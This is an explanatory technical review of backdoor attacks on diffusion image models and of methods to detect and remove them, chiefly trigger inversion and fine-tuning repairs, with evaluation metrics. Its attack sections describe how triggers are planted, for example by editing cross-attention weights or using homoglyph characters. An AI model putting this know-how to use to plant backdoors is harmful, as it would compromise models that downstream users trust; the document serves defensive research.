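# Removing backdoors from diffusion models while preserving image quality

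## Diffusion models, their backdoors and the aims of a repair

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing that noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion is a widely used diffusion model that works from a written prompt, and anyone can download its weights. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern in the starting noise or some characters or words in the prompt, and when it is present the model produces the attacker's target instead of an ordinary image.

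Few people can afford to train a large diffusion model, so many download one that somebody else has trained or fine-tuned. Someone who discovers a backdoor in a downloaded model can discard the model or repair it by changing its weights to disable the backdoor while leaving normal generation as it was. How hard the repair is depends on which part of the model contains the backdoor and what that part does.

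### From noise to image

The usual starting point is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training begins by spoiling real images. Over $T$ steps, often 1,000, a forward process mixes Gaussian noise into an image $x_0$, and a fixed schedule of small numbers $\beta_t$ sets how much noise enters at step $t$:

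$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

Adding Gaussian noise many times amounts to adding it once in a larger dose, so one can jump straight to any step. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. Then

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

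Early on, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the image is nearly intact. By step $T$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0, leaving noise with mean zero and variance one. Noise-triggered backdoors change this mean.

The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, takes the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise that went in. Training minimises the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$ over many images, steps and noise samples. To generate a new image, the sampler draws $x_T$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and then works backwards from $t = T$ to $t = 1$:

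$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad k_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Each pass, called a denoising step or timestep, subtracts a share $k_t$ of the predicted noise, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise $z$. The network uses the same weights at every step, with only the number $t$ to indicate how far denoising has progressed. Faster samplers such as DDIM keep the network but change the formula that applies its predictions, so that 50 steps can replace 1,000.

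In a text-to-image model, the prompt steers this loop. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three modules. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller "latent" form, where the noising and denoising happen, and expands them again. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, the embedding $c$. This encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. The U-Net predicts the noise, now with the prompt embedding as an extra input: $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, where $z_t$ is the noisy latent.

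At every step the U-Net makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$ of at least 1:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

Whatever a trigger word contributes to the conditional prediction, this formula amplifies too.

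The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In the notation of Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, each layer computes a query matrix $Q$ from the half-finished image, and from the text embedding it computes keys $K = W_k c$ and values $V = W_v c$. The output is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query vector. Each region of the image has a query and each token has a key. The match between the two decides how much of that token's value flows into that region, so every token gets its own map of where in the picture it acts. The matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ are therefore the point at which a word acquires its visual effect. Someone who changes them can change what a word draws without touching the text encoder or the rest of the U-Net.

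### Triggers in the starting noise

The simplest diffusion models take no prompt, so an attacker can mark only the noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) does this with an attack called BadDiffusion. In one demonstration, a model that normally generates faces produces a fixed picture of a cat when its input noise contains a faint pair of eyeglasses.

What the backdoored network has learned is a second forward process alongside the ordinary one. It starts from the target $x'_0$ and ends in noise centred on the trigger:

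$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $r$ is an image carrying the trigger pattern. As $t$ grows, the target fades and $r$ replaces it, so the noise at step $T$ has mean $r$ instead of zero, with the variance unchanged. The sampler produces the target when it starts from this shifted noise, and an ordinary image when it starts from noise with mean zero.

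*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023), published at about the same time, introduced an attack that shifts the mean of the noise and also shrinks its spread. The triggered noise follows $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \gamma^2 I)$ with $\mu = (1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the trigger image and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\gamma$ gives a strong trigger and little randomness. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies the triggered noise at the end of each backdoored chain as the key difference between TrojDiff and BadDiffusion. It adds that TrojDiff gives the trigger a separate schedule, while BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule. One version of TrojDiff blends a Hello Kitty picture into all of the noise, and another places a white square on one part of it. The survey's contrast between BadDiffusion's small pattern and TrojDiff's whole-image trigger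 therefore holds only for the first version.

The third attack, *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), generalises BadDiffusion. It writes the triggered noise at step $t$ as $\mathcal{N}(\hat\alpha(t)\,x'_0 + \hat\rho(t)\,r,\ \hat\beta^2(t) I)$, where $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ are whatever schedules the model uses for image content and noise, and $\hat\rho$ sets the size of the shift. The motivation was that BadDiffusion fails under samplers that treat denoising as an ordinary differential equation, such as DDIM. A repairer therefore cannot conclude that a backdoor is gone because its trigger does nothing under one sampler. TrojDiff raises the same difficulty, since its trigger works only when the attacker also switches the sampler to a special denoising formula.

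*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), the first framework for removing backdoors from diffusion models, describes all three attacks in the same way. In each, the gap between the triggered and the ordinary chain at step $t$ is a multiple of the trigger, and the network has to preserve that gap from one step to the next or the chain misses the target. A repairer can look for this preserved gap without knowing the trigger or the target.

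### Triggers in the prompt

Text-triggered backdoors follow no comparable pattern. The attacks alter different parts of the model by very different amounts. Wang and colleagues counted the changed parameters for four of the five attacks below. The fifth, textual inversion, adds a single new vector.

| Attack | What it changes | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 123 million |
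| BadT2I | U-Net | 860 million |
| DreamBooth backdoor | U-Net | 860 million |
| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | 19.2 million |
| Textual inversion backdoor | Embedding of one new token | One vector |

The attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) alters only the text encoder. Its typical trigger is a homoglyph, a character such as the Cyrillic "о" that looks identical to a Latin letter but has a different code. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the encoder outputs the embedding of a different prompt, or of the same prompt with an attribute added. The U-Net works normally and generates an image that matches the substituted embedding. A repair can therefore leave the U-Net unchanged. Replacing the encoder with an original copy would also work, provided the repairer has one and knows that the encoder is at fault.

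BadT2I, the attack of Zhai and colleagues, instead leaves the text encoder clean and puts the backdoor in the U-Net, where fine-tuning spreads it over all the weights. The caption-triggered version of VillanDiffusion also leaves the encoder untouched, so inspecting or replacing the encoder does not help against either attack.

EvilEdit changes 2.2% of the U-Net's parameters, all of them in the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. After the edit, the trigger's keys and values nearly match those of the target's name, so the trigger "beautiful cat" can produce an image of a zebra. The edit also preserves the normal meanings of "beautiful" and "cat" as separate words, so testing the vocabulary one word at a time would not reveal the backdoor. Methods for editing cross-attention are natural candidates for a repair because the location of the changes is narrow and known in advance.

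Personalisation methods, which teach a model a new object from a handful of pictures, can also be used to plant backdoors. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares two of them. Textual inversion adds a new token to the dictionary and learns an embedding for it while the U-Net stays frozen. The token can be an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful dog", entered as a single unit. If its embedding points to the attacker's object, the backdoor is entirely in that embedding, so it works only when the prompt contains the token, and deleting the dictionary entry removes it. DreamBooth keeps the existing tokens and adjusts the U-Net, so the association between trigger and target is stored in weights that the model also uses to generate everything else.

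These triggers are all specific strings of text. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a newer attack whose trigger is a meaning, so differently worded prompts can set it off. The backdoor is again stored in the cross-attention layers. A repair that begins by identifying the trigger token can't do so here, because no single token triggers the attack.

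### What the trigger produces

The target matters to a repairer about as much as the location. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs nine attacks and four defences on DDPM and Stable Diffusion v1.5, sorts targets by how the trigger changes the image. The trigger may replace the whole output with one fixed image, stamp a patch on an otherwise normal image, replace one object with another (a dog becomes a cat), or impose a style such as black and white. *BackdoorDM* also introduces a fifth type, in which an extra object appears. TrojDiff can also target a whole class, so that triggered noise yields varied pictures of, say, horses.

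A fixed image is the most conspicuous of these targets. Every triggered input produces the same picture, so a repairer who has a candidate trigger can generate a batch of images and measure how similar they are, as An and colleagues do. In text-to-image models, the attention maps may also reveal the backdoor. When a trigger is present, the maps for different tokens can become nearly identical, presumably because the other words no longer correspond to anything in the image. Lin and colleagues saw this in a VillanDiffusion model with a fixed-image target, but not in an EvilEdit model that swapped one object for another, where each token kept a distinct map. A defence that relies on the maps becoming similar would miss the EvilEdit backdoor.

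Object replacement poses a different problem because the target is something the model should be able to draw. The repair has to break the link between the trigger and cats while preserving the model's ability to draw cats. A method that erases the target concept would damage normal use.

The repair in *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025), which retrains the model to match its own trigger-free behaviour, worked less well on styles than on patches. The paper attributes this to a style being "more diffusely embedded across the image". The best variant still removed the style trigger on 93 of 100 random test prompts.

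Some targets are also harder to plant than others. With GPT-4o as the judge, Lin and colleagues found that BadT2I succeeded on 99.6% of triggered prompts when the target was a patch, 91.3% when it was a style, and 40.3% when it was replacing a dog with a cat. They suggest that a target is easier to implant when it does not conflict with the prompt. A repair that lowers the success rate to zero has therefore removed much less when the target was the object replacement than when it was the patch.

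### The repairer's position

The typical victim in this literature is a person or small company that downloads a model from a site such as Hugging Face, checks that its images look good, perhaps computes a quality score, and starts using it. Attackers design backdoored models to pass these checks. The repairer has what security researchers call white-box access, which means they have the model's weights and can run it on any input, read its internal activations and retrain any part of it.

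The defender may have almost nothing else. An and colleagues assume no knowledge of the attack and no real training images. Their removal method needs clean images, but the backdoored model can supply them because it generates normal images from ordinary noise. Training on these synthetic images gave results competitive with using 10% of the real data. A frozen copy of the suspect model also behaves correctly on clean inputs, so it can serve as a reference for the repair even when no trustworthy original exists. However, if the attack has already damaged normal generation, the copy will pass that damage on to the repaired model.

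Repairs differ most in how much the repairer knows about the trigger, and this largely determines the choice of method. With a noise trigger, the repairer usually knows nothing and must reconstruct the trigger from the model. With a text trigger, the repairer may have a suspicious prompt to start from. *T2IShield* (Wang et al., 2024) flags such prompts, then locates the trigger by binary search, testing smaller and smaller pieces of the prompt. Its localisation reached an F1 score of 86.4% (F1 combines the share of real triggers found with the share of reported triggers that are real), so the search sometimes picks the wrong words, and a repair aimed at the wrong words will do little good. Other methods, including the one in *Sealing The Backdoor*, assume the trigger is known. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) retrains the denoising steps that look abnormal, without locating the trigger, and reports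 attack success near zero.

Repairing a backdoored model is worthwhile because what it has learned is valuable. An and colleagues note that one can always decline to deploy such a model, but this means losing its legitimate abilities. That loss can be serious for someone who has built a product on a particular fine-tuned model with no clean version available elsewhere. The case for repair is weak when a clean original can be downloaded for free. Simply training the model further on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor; An and colleagues found that naive fine-tuning left it in place.

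Some defences don't change the weights, so they are not repairs in this sense. For example, a service can screen prompts for odd characters. Chou and colleagues report accidentally finding in their BadDiffusion experiments that clipping the estimated image to the normal pixel range at every denoising step made the backdoor ineffective, with almost no loss of image quality. In their later VillanDiffusion experiments, clipping was less effective with other models and samplers. These defences also give no protection when someone runs the same weights without them.

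### Measuring a repair

A repair has to disable the trigger and preserve everything else, and each goal needs its own measurements. The usual measure of the first is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. A good repair brings the ASR close to zero, or more exactly to the rate a clean model would show by chance.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the target. If the target is a fixed image, pixels can be compared, and papers on noise triggers often report the mean squared error (MSE) between output and target instead of an ASR. A low MSE means that the backdoor works, so a repair should raise it. For an object swap, a person or a model has to judge the image. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the trigger, had an image classifier label them, and reported an ASR of 100% for EvilEdit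 with a zebra as the target. Lin and colleagues ran EvilEdit with a cat in place of a dog and measured an ASR of 37.1% with a classifier and 61.1% with GPT-4o. They point out that a classifier's categories are often finer or coarser than the target. The 24-point gap comes from the judge alone, so ASR figures from different papers are not comparable unless the judge, the trigger and the target all match. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a rate suits this kind of attack and instead measured how close the triggered prompt's embedding came to the target's.

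ASR also doesn't measure the rest of the picture, so Lin and colleagues use a preservation success rate, for which GPT-4o judges whether the parts of the prompt unrelated to the target still appear. The rate was 5.5% for Rickrolling the Artist with a target prompt, because that attack discards the user's text, and 85.25% for EvilEdit. The measure was designed to evaluate attacks, but it is also relevant to repaired models, which should respond to a triggered prompt by drawing what it would have produced without the trigger. A model that draws only a grey smear fails to do this but can still have an ASR of zero.

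The standard measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). One passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through an image-recognition network called Inception and records a vector of features for each image. With $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for those of the generated ones,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

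The first term is the distance between the two averages, and the second compares how the features vary around them. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better. Because FID is computed over whole sets of images, it may not reflect what happens in individual ones.

Clean FID is computed on images from ordinary inputs and measures how much a repair has degraded image quality. Its absolute value depends on the set-up. With 10,000 captions from the MS-COCO collection, unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 17.05 in Struppek and colleagues' experiments (version 1.4) and 16.16 in those of Wang and colleagues (version 1.5). This 0.89 gap is nearly seven times the 0.13 by which EvilEdit worsened the score, so clean FID is best compared only within one experiment. Triggered FID is computed on images from triggered inputs. When the target is a fixed image, the triggered set has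 almost no variety, the covariance $\Sigma_g$ shrinks towards zero, and the score is poor until a repair restores normal output. Triggered FID can be good while the backdoor is fully active if the target is another ordinary object, because the triggered images may all be decent photographs.

FID takes no account of the prompt. The CLIP score fills that gap by passing the prompt $y$ through CLIP's text encoder $\mathcal{T}$ and the image $x$ through its image encoder $\mathcal{I}$, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

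$$\text{CLIP}(y, x) = \frac{\mathcal{T}(y)\cdot \mathcal{I}(x)}{\|\mathcal{T}(y)\|\,\|\mathcal{I}(x)\|}$$

Papers usually multiply the CLIP score by 100. On clean prompts, the unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 26.33 in Wang and colleagues' test, and a repair should keep the score near its original level. On triggered prompts, the score's meaning depends on which text the image is compared with. If the text describes the backdoor's target, a high score means the backdoor works, and a repair should lower it. If the text is the user's own prompt, a repair should raise the score.

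LPIPS, which measures how different two images look to a person, is stricter than either. The experimenter gives two models the same prompt and starting noise and compares the resulting images pair by pair, so LPIPS detects changes that don't change the averages.

All the quality measures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect whether a repair appears to reduce image quality. One of the backdoored face models in the BadDiffusion experiments had an FID about 10% better than the clean model it came from, probably in part because of the extra training. A repair could lose that whole gain and so appear harmful compared with the backdoored model, even though its images were as good as the clean model's.

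## Reconstructing an unknown trigger from the model

In trigger inversion, the defender tries to recover a noise trigger from the model's weights alone. The defender treats the trigger as an unknown image $\tau$, the same size as the starting noise, and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until the model behaves as a backdoored model would. The result can then guide repair by fine-tuning or pruning.

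Trigger reconstruction comes from work on image classifiers, where it is easier because there is only a short list of labels. The defender can try each label as the attacker's target and search for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to images. A diffusion model has no labels to try, and its target could be any image, so the search has to rely on a sign of the backdoor that appears whatever the target is.

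### The shift condition

The preserved gap between the triggered and the ordinary chain is such a symptom, and An and colleagues turn it into an equation. They write $M$ for the denoising network, $x_c^t$ for a noisy image at step $t$ of an ordinary chain, and $\lambda^t$ for the size of the gap at that step, as a multiple of the trigger (the superscripts are labels, not powers). A trigger $\tau$ should then satisfy

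$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(x_c^t+\lambda^t\tau,\,t)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[M(x_c^t,\,t)\big]=\lambda^{t-1}\tau$$

Adding a scaled copy of the trigger to the input should shift the network's average output in the trigger's direction. There is no reason to expect this from an arbitrary pattern.

Most of these networks predict the added noise, which has mean zero, so the second average vanishes. The condition should hold at every step, but testing it at an intermediate step means running the sampler down to that step to obtain $x_c^t$. An and colleagues avoid this by using only step $T$, where the ordinary input is plain Gaussian noise. The triggered input at step $T$ is noise centred on $\tau$ itself, so $\lambda^T=1$. That leaves one unknown coefficient, $\lambda^{T-1}$, which they shorten to $\lambda$:

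$$\text{Loss}(\tau)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

They chose $\lambda$ by trial, testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models, and 0.5 gave the best detection. The search, which is the first stage of their Elijah framework, then runs as follows:

1. Fill $\tau$ with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a batch of Gaussian noise images (100 of them for a model that makes 32×32 images).
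3. Add $\tau$ to each, pass the batch through the network once at step $T$, and average the outputs.
4. Measure the distance between this average and $0.5\,\tau$, and compute its gradient with respect to $\tau$.
5. Move $\tau$ a little way down the gradient, leaving the model's weights alone.
6. Return to step 2, for 100 rounds with a DDPM or 10 with a latent diffusion model.

Each round needs only one pass through the network, without generating a finished image, so the search takes little compute. An attacker who knew about the search might keep step $T$ clean and begin the shift at step $T-1$. An and colleagues tried this, and the attack failed because step $T$ did not pass on the shift that the later steps needed.

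### The trivial answer and the uniformity score

The loss is flawed because an all-zero trigger nearly minimizes it for both clean and backdoored models. When $\tau=0$, the loss reduces to $\|\mathbb{E}[M(\epsilon,T)]\|$, which is close to zero for any well-trained noise predictor.

Elijah's loss doesn't exclude $\tau = 0$, because it has no penalty for a small $\tau$ and no minimum size. The only protection is the random start combined with a fixed number of rounds. For a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, the start is at a distance of about 32 from zero, and the method relies on gradient descent reaching a working trigger before it reaches zero. This often happens in practice, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

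If the search ends at zero, the failure is easy to recognize, because adding nothing to the noise leaves the model generating ordinary, varied images. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this trivial answer to detect backdoors. Inversion on a clean model tends to end near zero, so a reconstructed trigger whose distribution is far from that of a clean model is evidence of a backdoor.

The more common check is on the images. An and colleagues add the candidate trigger to fresh noise, generate 16 images, and compute a uniformity score, the average distance between pairs:

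$$S=\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\,\|x_i-x_j\|$$

A working trigger for a fixed-image target gives a score near zero. An and colleagues combine this score with a measure of image noise, since a meaningless shift often makes a clean model produce noisy images.

The score is less useful when the target varies. In *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, Truong and Le (2025) planted backdoors with three targets each. Their image-based check classified only 66% of models correctly, while a check on the trigger's distribution classified 98% correctly. When they instead made the triggers resemble Gaussian noise, the image-based check was 97% accurate and the distribution check 47%. They recommend flagging a model if either check flags it.

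### Using more than one denoising step

A single step puts only one constraint on $\tau$, and the value 0.5 had no derivation behind it. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, tackled both problems by calculating the coefficient for every step. In BadDiffusion, forward step $t$ adds $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})$ times the trigger. The sampler can remove it only through the predicted noise, which it multiplies by a known factor. Matching the amount added with the amount removed shows how much of the trigger the predicted noise must contain:

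$$\lambda_t=\frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At step $T$, $\bar\alpha_T$ is almost 0 and $\alpha_T$ is just below 1, so $\lambda_T$ is almost exactly one half, the value An and colleagues had found by trial. Their appendix also lists the same expression, up to a sign, as the shift that BadDiffusion teaches the network. As denoising proceeds, $\lambda_t$ falls towards zero, so the early steps carry most of the information about the trigger.

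However, $\lambda=0.5$ doesn't work in every case. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), which introduces a newer attack, reports that Elijah's inversion recovered no triggers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs, with $\lambda=0.5$, and did better with $\lambda=1$.

The formula contains neither the trigger nor the target, which is what makes it useful to a defender. It does depend on the attack. TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion have formulas of their own, and TrojDiff's includes the blending number $\gamma$ that the attacker picks. Truong and Le therefore also offer a way to measure the coefficients. The defender plants a second backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, using a made-up trigger $\hat\delta$, runs the triggered chain, and reads off

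$$\lambda_t=\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*,t)\cdot\hat\delta}{\|\hat\delta\|^2}$$

where $x_t^*$ is the noisy image that the sampler has reached at step $t$. Eight different pairs of trigger and target gave nearly the same curve. But the defender still has to choose some attack for planting the second backdoor, and if it isn't the one the real attacker used, the coefficients could be wrong.

With the coefficients in hand, PureDiffusion minimises

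$$L_{\text{shift}}=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*,t)-\lambda_t\tau\big\|^2$$

where the sampler now starts from noise plus the candidate $\tau$. This costs more than Elijah's loss because the gradient must travel back through every step from $t$ to $T$. The 2024 version used only the first 10 denoising steps. The 2025 version uses the first 50 and takes about 40 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

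The 2025 version adds a second stage, which uses a consistency loss. When the trigger is present, two chains that start from different noise should head for the same target, so Truong and Le subtract each chain's own noise from the network's prediction and penalise any difference between the results. In their tests, the shift loss alone gave triggers that worked on 92.8% of attempts but lay 29.8 from the true trigger in L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). The consistency loss alone gave closer triggers, at a distance of 19.3, but they worked on only 72.9% of attempts. Using the shift loss first and then the consistency loss gave triggers that worked on 93.1% of attempts and lay 18.3 from the true trigger.

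DIFFDEFEND, which Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling*, published in May 2026, learns the coefficients along with the trigger instead of calculating them. It picks a few widely spaced steps, such as 1000, 500 and 250, and minimises the sum

$$L(\tau,\{\lambda_t\})=\sum_{t}\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\lambda_t\tau,\,t)]-\lambda_{t'}\tau\big\|^2$$

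Here $t'$ is another of the chosen steps. Step 500 is paired with 1000, 250 with 500, and 1000 with 250. The search starts from a Gaussian $\tau$ with every $\lambda_t$ equal to 1, and 500 rounds take about 15 minutes on an A6000 GPU.

The motivation is reasonable, since several constraints should identify the trigger better than one. The loss is harder to justify, because the original condition links neighbouring steps and the steps used here are hundreds apart. At steps 500 and 250, the network also receives pure noise plus the trigger, whereas in a real chain an image would already have begun to form.

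Learning the coefficients also creates new trivial solutions, because if every $\lambda_t$ is zero, every term is close to zero whatever $\tau$ is. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that the loss reaches zero only at the true trigger of a backdoored model, and they exclude $\tau=0$ by requiring its norm to be positive. Their published algorithm doesn't impose this requirement, which wouldn't rule out zero coefficients anyway. The loss also can't determine the trigger's strength, because it depends only on the products $\lambda_t\tau$, and doubling $\tau$ while halving every coefficient leaves them unchanged. Any success in recovering the strength must come from the starting values and learning rates.

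### Searching for inputs that make outputs alike

TERD relies less on the size of the shift. As Truong and Le describe it, the first stage compares the network's results on two different noise inputs that both carry the candidate trigger. The defender doesn't know the target, but if both results should lie close to the same unknown point, they should also lie close to each other. TERD uses this property, the triangle inequality, to obtain a loss that the defender can compute. The first stage estimates the trigger using a substitute distribution, and a second stage refines the estimate with a multi-step sampler. The second stage generates images with the estimated trigger, treats them as the attacker's target, and adjusts the trigger to fit them. If the first estimate is poor, these images may be wrong, and the second stage would then fit the trigger to the wrong target.

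Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, dispense with the shift coefficients altogether. In each round they add the candidate trigger to a batch of noise and run the sampler to the end. An image encoder (CLIP's) then turns the finished pictures into vectors $Z_i$, and the loss falls as the vectors become more alike:

$$\ell_s=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}\cos(Z_i,Z_j)}{n^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of vectors. An all-zero trigger scores badly here, because ordinary noise gives varied pictures.

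This search can also return trivial answers. Jiang and colleagues found that even clean models have "natural triggers", inputs that make every output the same, typically a plain colour or meaningless noise. Because an attacker's target is normally a recognisable picture, they added a penalty for images with extremely low or extremely high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. The penalty raised the share of attempts in which the recovered triggers worked from 44–61% to 84–92%, depending on the attack.

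The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if more than half of the pictures are near-duplicates. It generates a full batch in every round, so it is slow for BadDiffusion models, whose sampler needs 1,000 steps. It is faster for models that work with a 50-step sampler. But the method can handle TrojDiff backdoors whose target is a whole class of images, such as horses, because the encoder places different pictures of horses close together.

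### How close the reconstructed triggers come

Truong and Le (2025) give the most detailed comparison. They chose triggers that are hard to invert and tested three methods on DDPMs trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the share of attempts in which the inverted trigger produced the target, followed by that trigger's L2 distance from the true trigger.

| Trigger and target | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
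|---|---|---|---|
| House, cat | 91%, 29.3 | 94%, 13.9 | 100%, 12.4 |
| House, hat | 92%, 32.0 | 96%, 12.8 | 99%, 12.7 |
| Warning sign 1, cat | 95%, 30.3 | 97%, 13.0 | 99%, 12.8 |
| Warning sign 1, hat | 78%, 31.1 | 0%, 39.2 | 89%, 14.3 |
| Warning sign 2, cat | 12%, 36.4 | 0%, 41.2 | 79%, 22.6 |
| Tree, hat | 51%, 35.2 | 0%, 41.2 | 89%, 23.3 |
| Small stop sign, hat | 28%, 38.7 | 0%, 40.3 | 91%, 15.6 |
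| Large stop sign, hat | 0%, 40.4 | 0%, 39.9 | 69%, 26.3 |

An L2 distance of 12.4 over 3,072 values means a typical error of about 0.22 per value, and a distance of 40 means about 0.72, on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1. Even the best reconstructions therefore match the trigger only roughly. TERD either succeeded almost completely or failed completely, as one would expect if its refinement stage amplifies whatever the first estimate got right or wrong. It did better on the attackers' default triggers. For TrojDiff's, its average distance was 4.9, lower than PureDiffusion's 6.0.

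A reconstructed trigger can work without closely matching the real one. In the 2024 version, the attacker's warning-sign trigger, with a cat as its target, succeeded on 62.5% of attempts. Elijah's reconstruction, at a distance of 29.9, succeeded on 93.8%, and PureDiffusion's, at 31.7, on 100%. These distances contradict the paper's statement that PureDiffusion was closer in every case. An and colleagues also found that the inverted trigger usually differs from the real one. The backdoor evidently responds to a family of patterns, and the attacker's is not always the most effective. An imperfect reconstruction may therefore be enough to expose the behaviour, but disabling one pattern might leave others working.

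Elijah's reported success rates vary widely between papers, and most come from papers proposing a competing method. Jiang and colleagues found that its triggers worked in 56% of attempts against BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 and 100% with face models, but in no more than 12% against any kind of VillanDiffusion model. Their own method reached 83% to 100% on all of these, and 71% to 73% when TrojDiff's target was a class. Truong and Le's two papers report 19% and 78% for Elijah with the same warning-sign trigger and hat target. The earlier paper may have used only 16 images per test, since all its rates are multiples of 6.25%, but sampling error alone would not explain such a large gap. Differences in how the backdoored models were trained, or in the random start, might explain it.

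Accurate detection does not prove that a method has recovered the trigger accurately. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on VillanDiffusion face models with fast samplers, Elijah's detector classified every model correctly, although none of the triggers Elijah reconstructed produced the target. The two image scores still differed between clean and backdoored models, whatever the reason. That difference is enough to flag a backdoored model, but a repair that relies on the trigger needs one that produces the target.

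Yang and colleagues report that their joint loss cut the mean squared error between inverted and true triggers from 0.156 with one step to 0.043 with two and 0.018 with three. On a 32×32 image, 0.018 would be an L2 distance of about 7.4, lower than almost all those compared above. But they give only one figure for each method, don't break the results down by attack or model type, and don't report a success rate for the inverted triggers. They also criticise the single-step method for setting its coefficient to 1, although An and colleagues used 0.5. If Yang and colleagues ran their baseline with 1, part of the improvement may come from the difference in coefficient.

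Results also depend on how strongly the attacker trained the backdoor. Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD performed poorly when only 10% of the training data carried the trigger, and that all three methods improved as the share rose towards 50%. More generally, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence-funded research programme on backdoors, warns that inversion needs careful tuning and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target.

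### Where the linear assumption fails

Every method based on the shift assumes that the network responds to the trigger linearly: twice the trigger in the input gives twice the shift in the output. An and colleagues adopted this as a modelling choice and justified it by results. Yang and colleagues try to derive it. For a small enough shift, one can approximate the network by its value at the clean input plus a linear term,

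$$M(x_c^t+\lambda^t\tau,\,t)\approx M(x_c^t,\,t)+J\,\lambda^t\tau$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the network's sensitivities to each input pixel. They argue that backdoor training shapes $J$ so that the last term equals $\lambda^{t-1}\tau$, which gives the shift condition.

Triggers are not always small, however. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on two-dimensional toy data, the linear relation began to break down only when the trigger pushed the network's internal units into saturation, where a larger input hardly changes their output. Yang and colleagues also expect the relation to weaken if an attacker designs a highly nonlinear trigger, or in text-to-image models, where the prompt also influences the image. Diff-Cleanse should be less affected because it doesn't need the coefficients to be right at every step, though it still uses the attacks' linear formula to approximate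 its gradients.

### Why text triggers need another method

A text trigger does not change the starting noise. The mean at step $T$ is zero with or without the trigger, so there is no shift to follow. The loss is also undefined, because it requires the difference between the network's output, which is an image-sized array, and the trigger, which is a list of tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore list text triggers as a limitation of their method.

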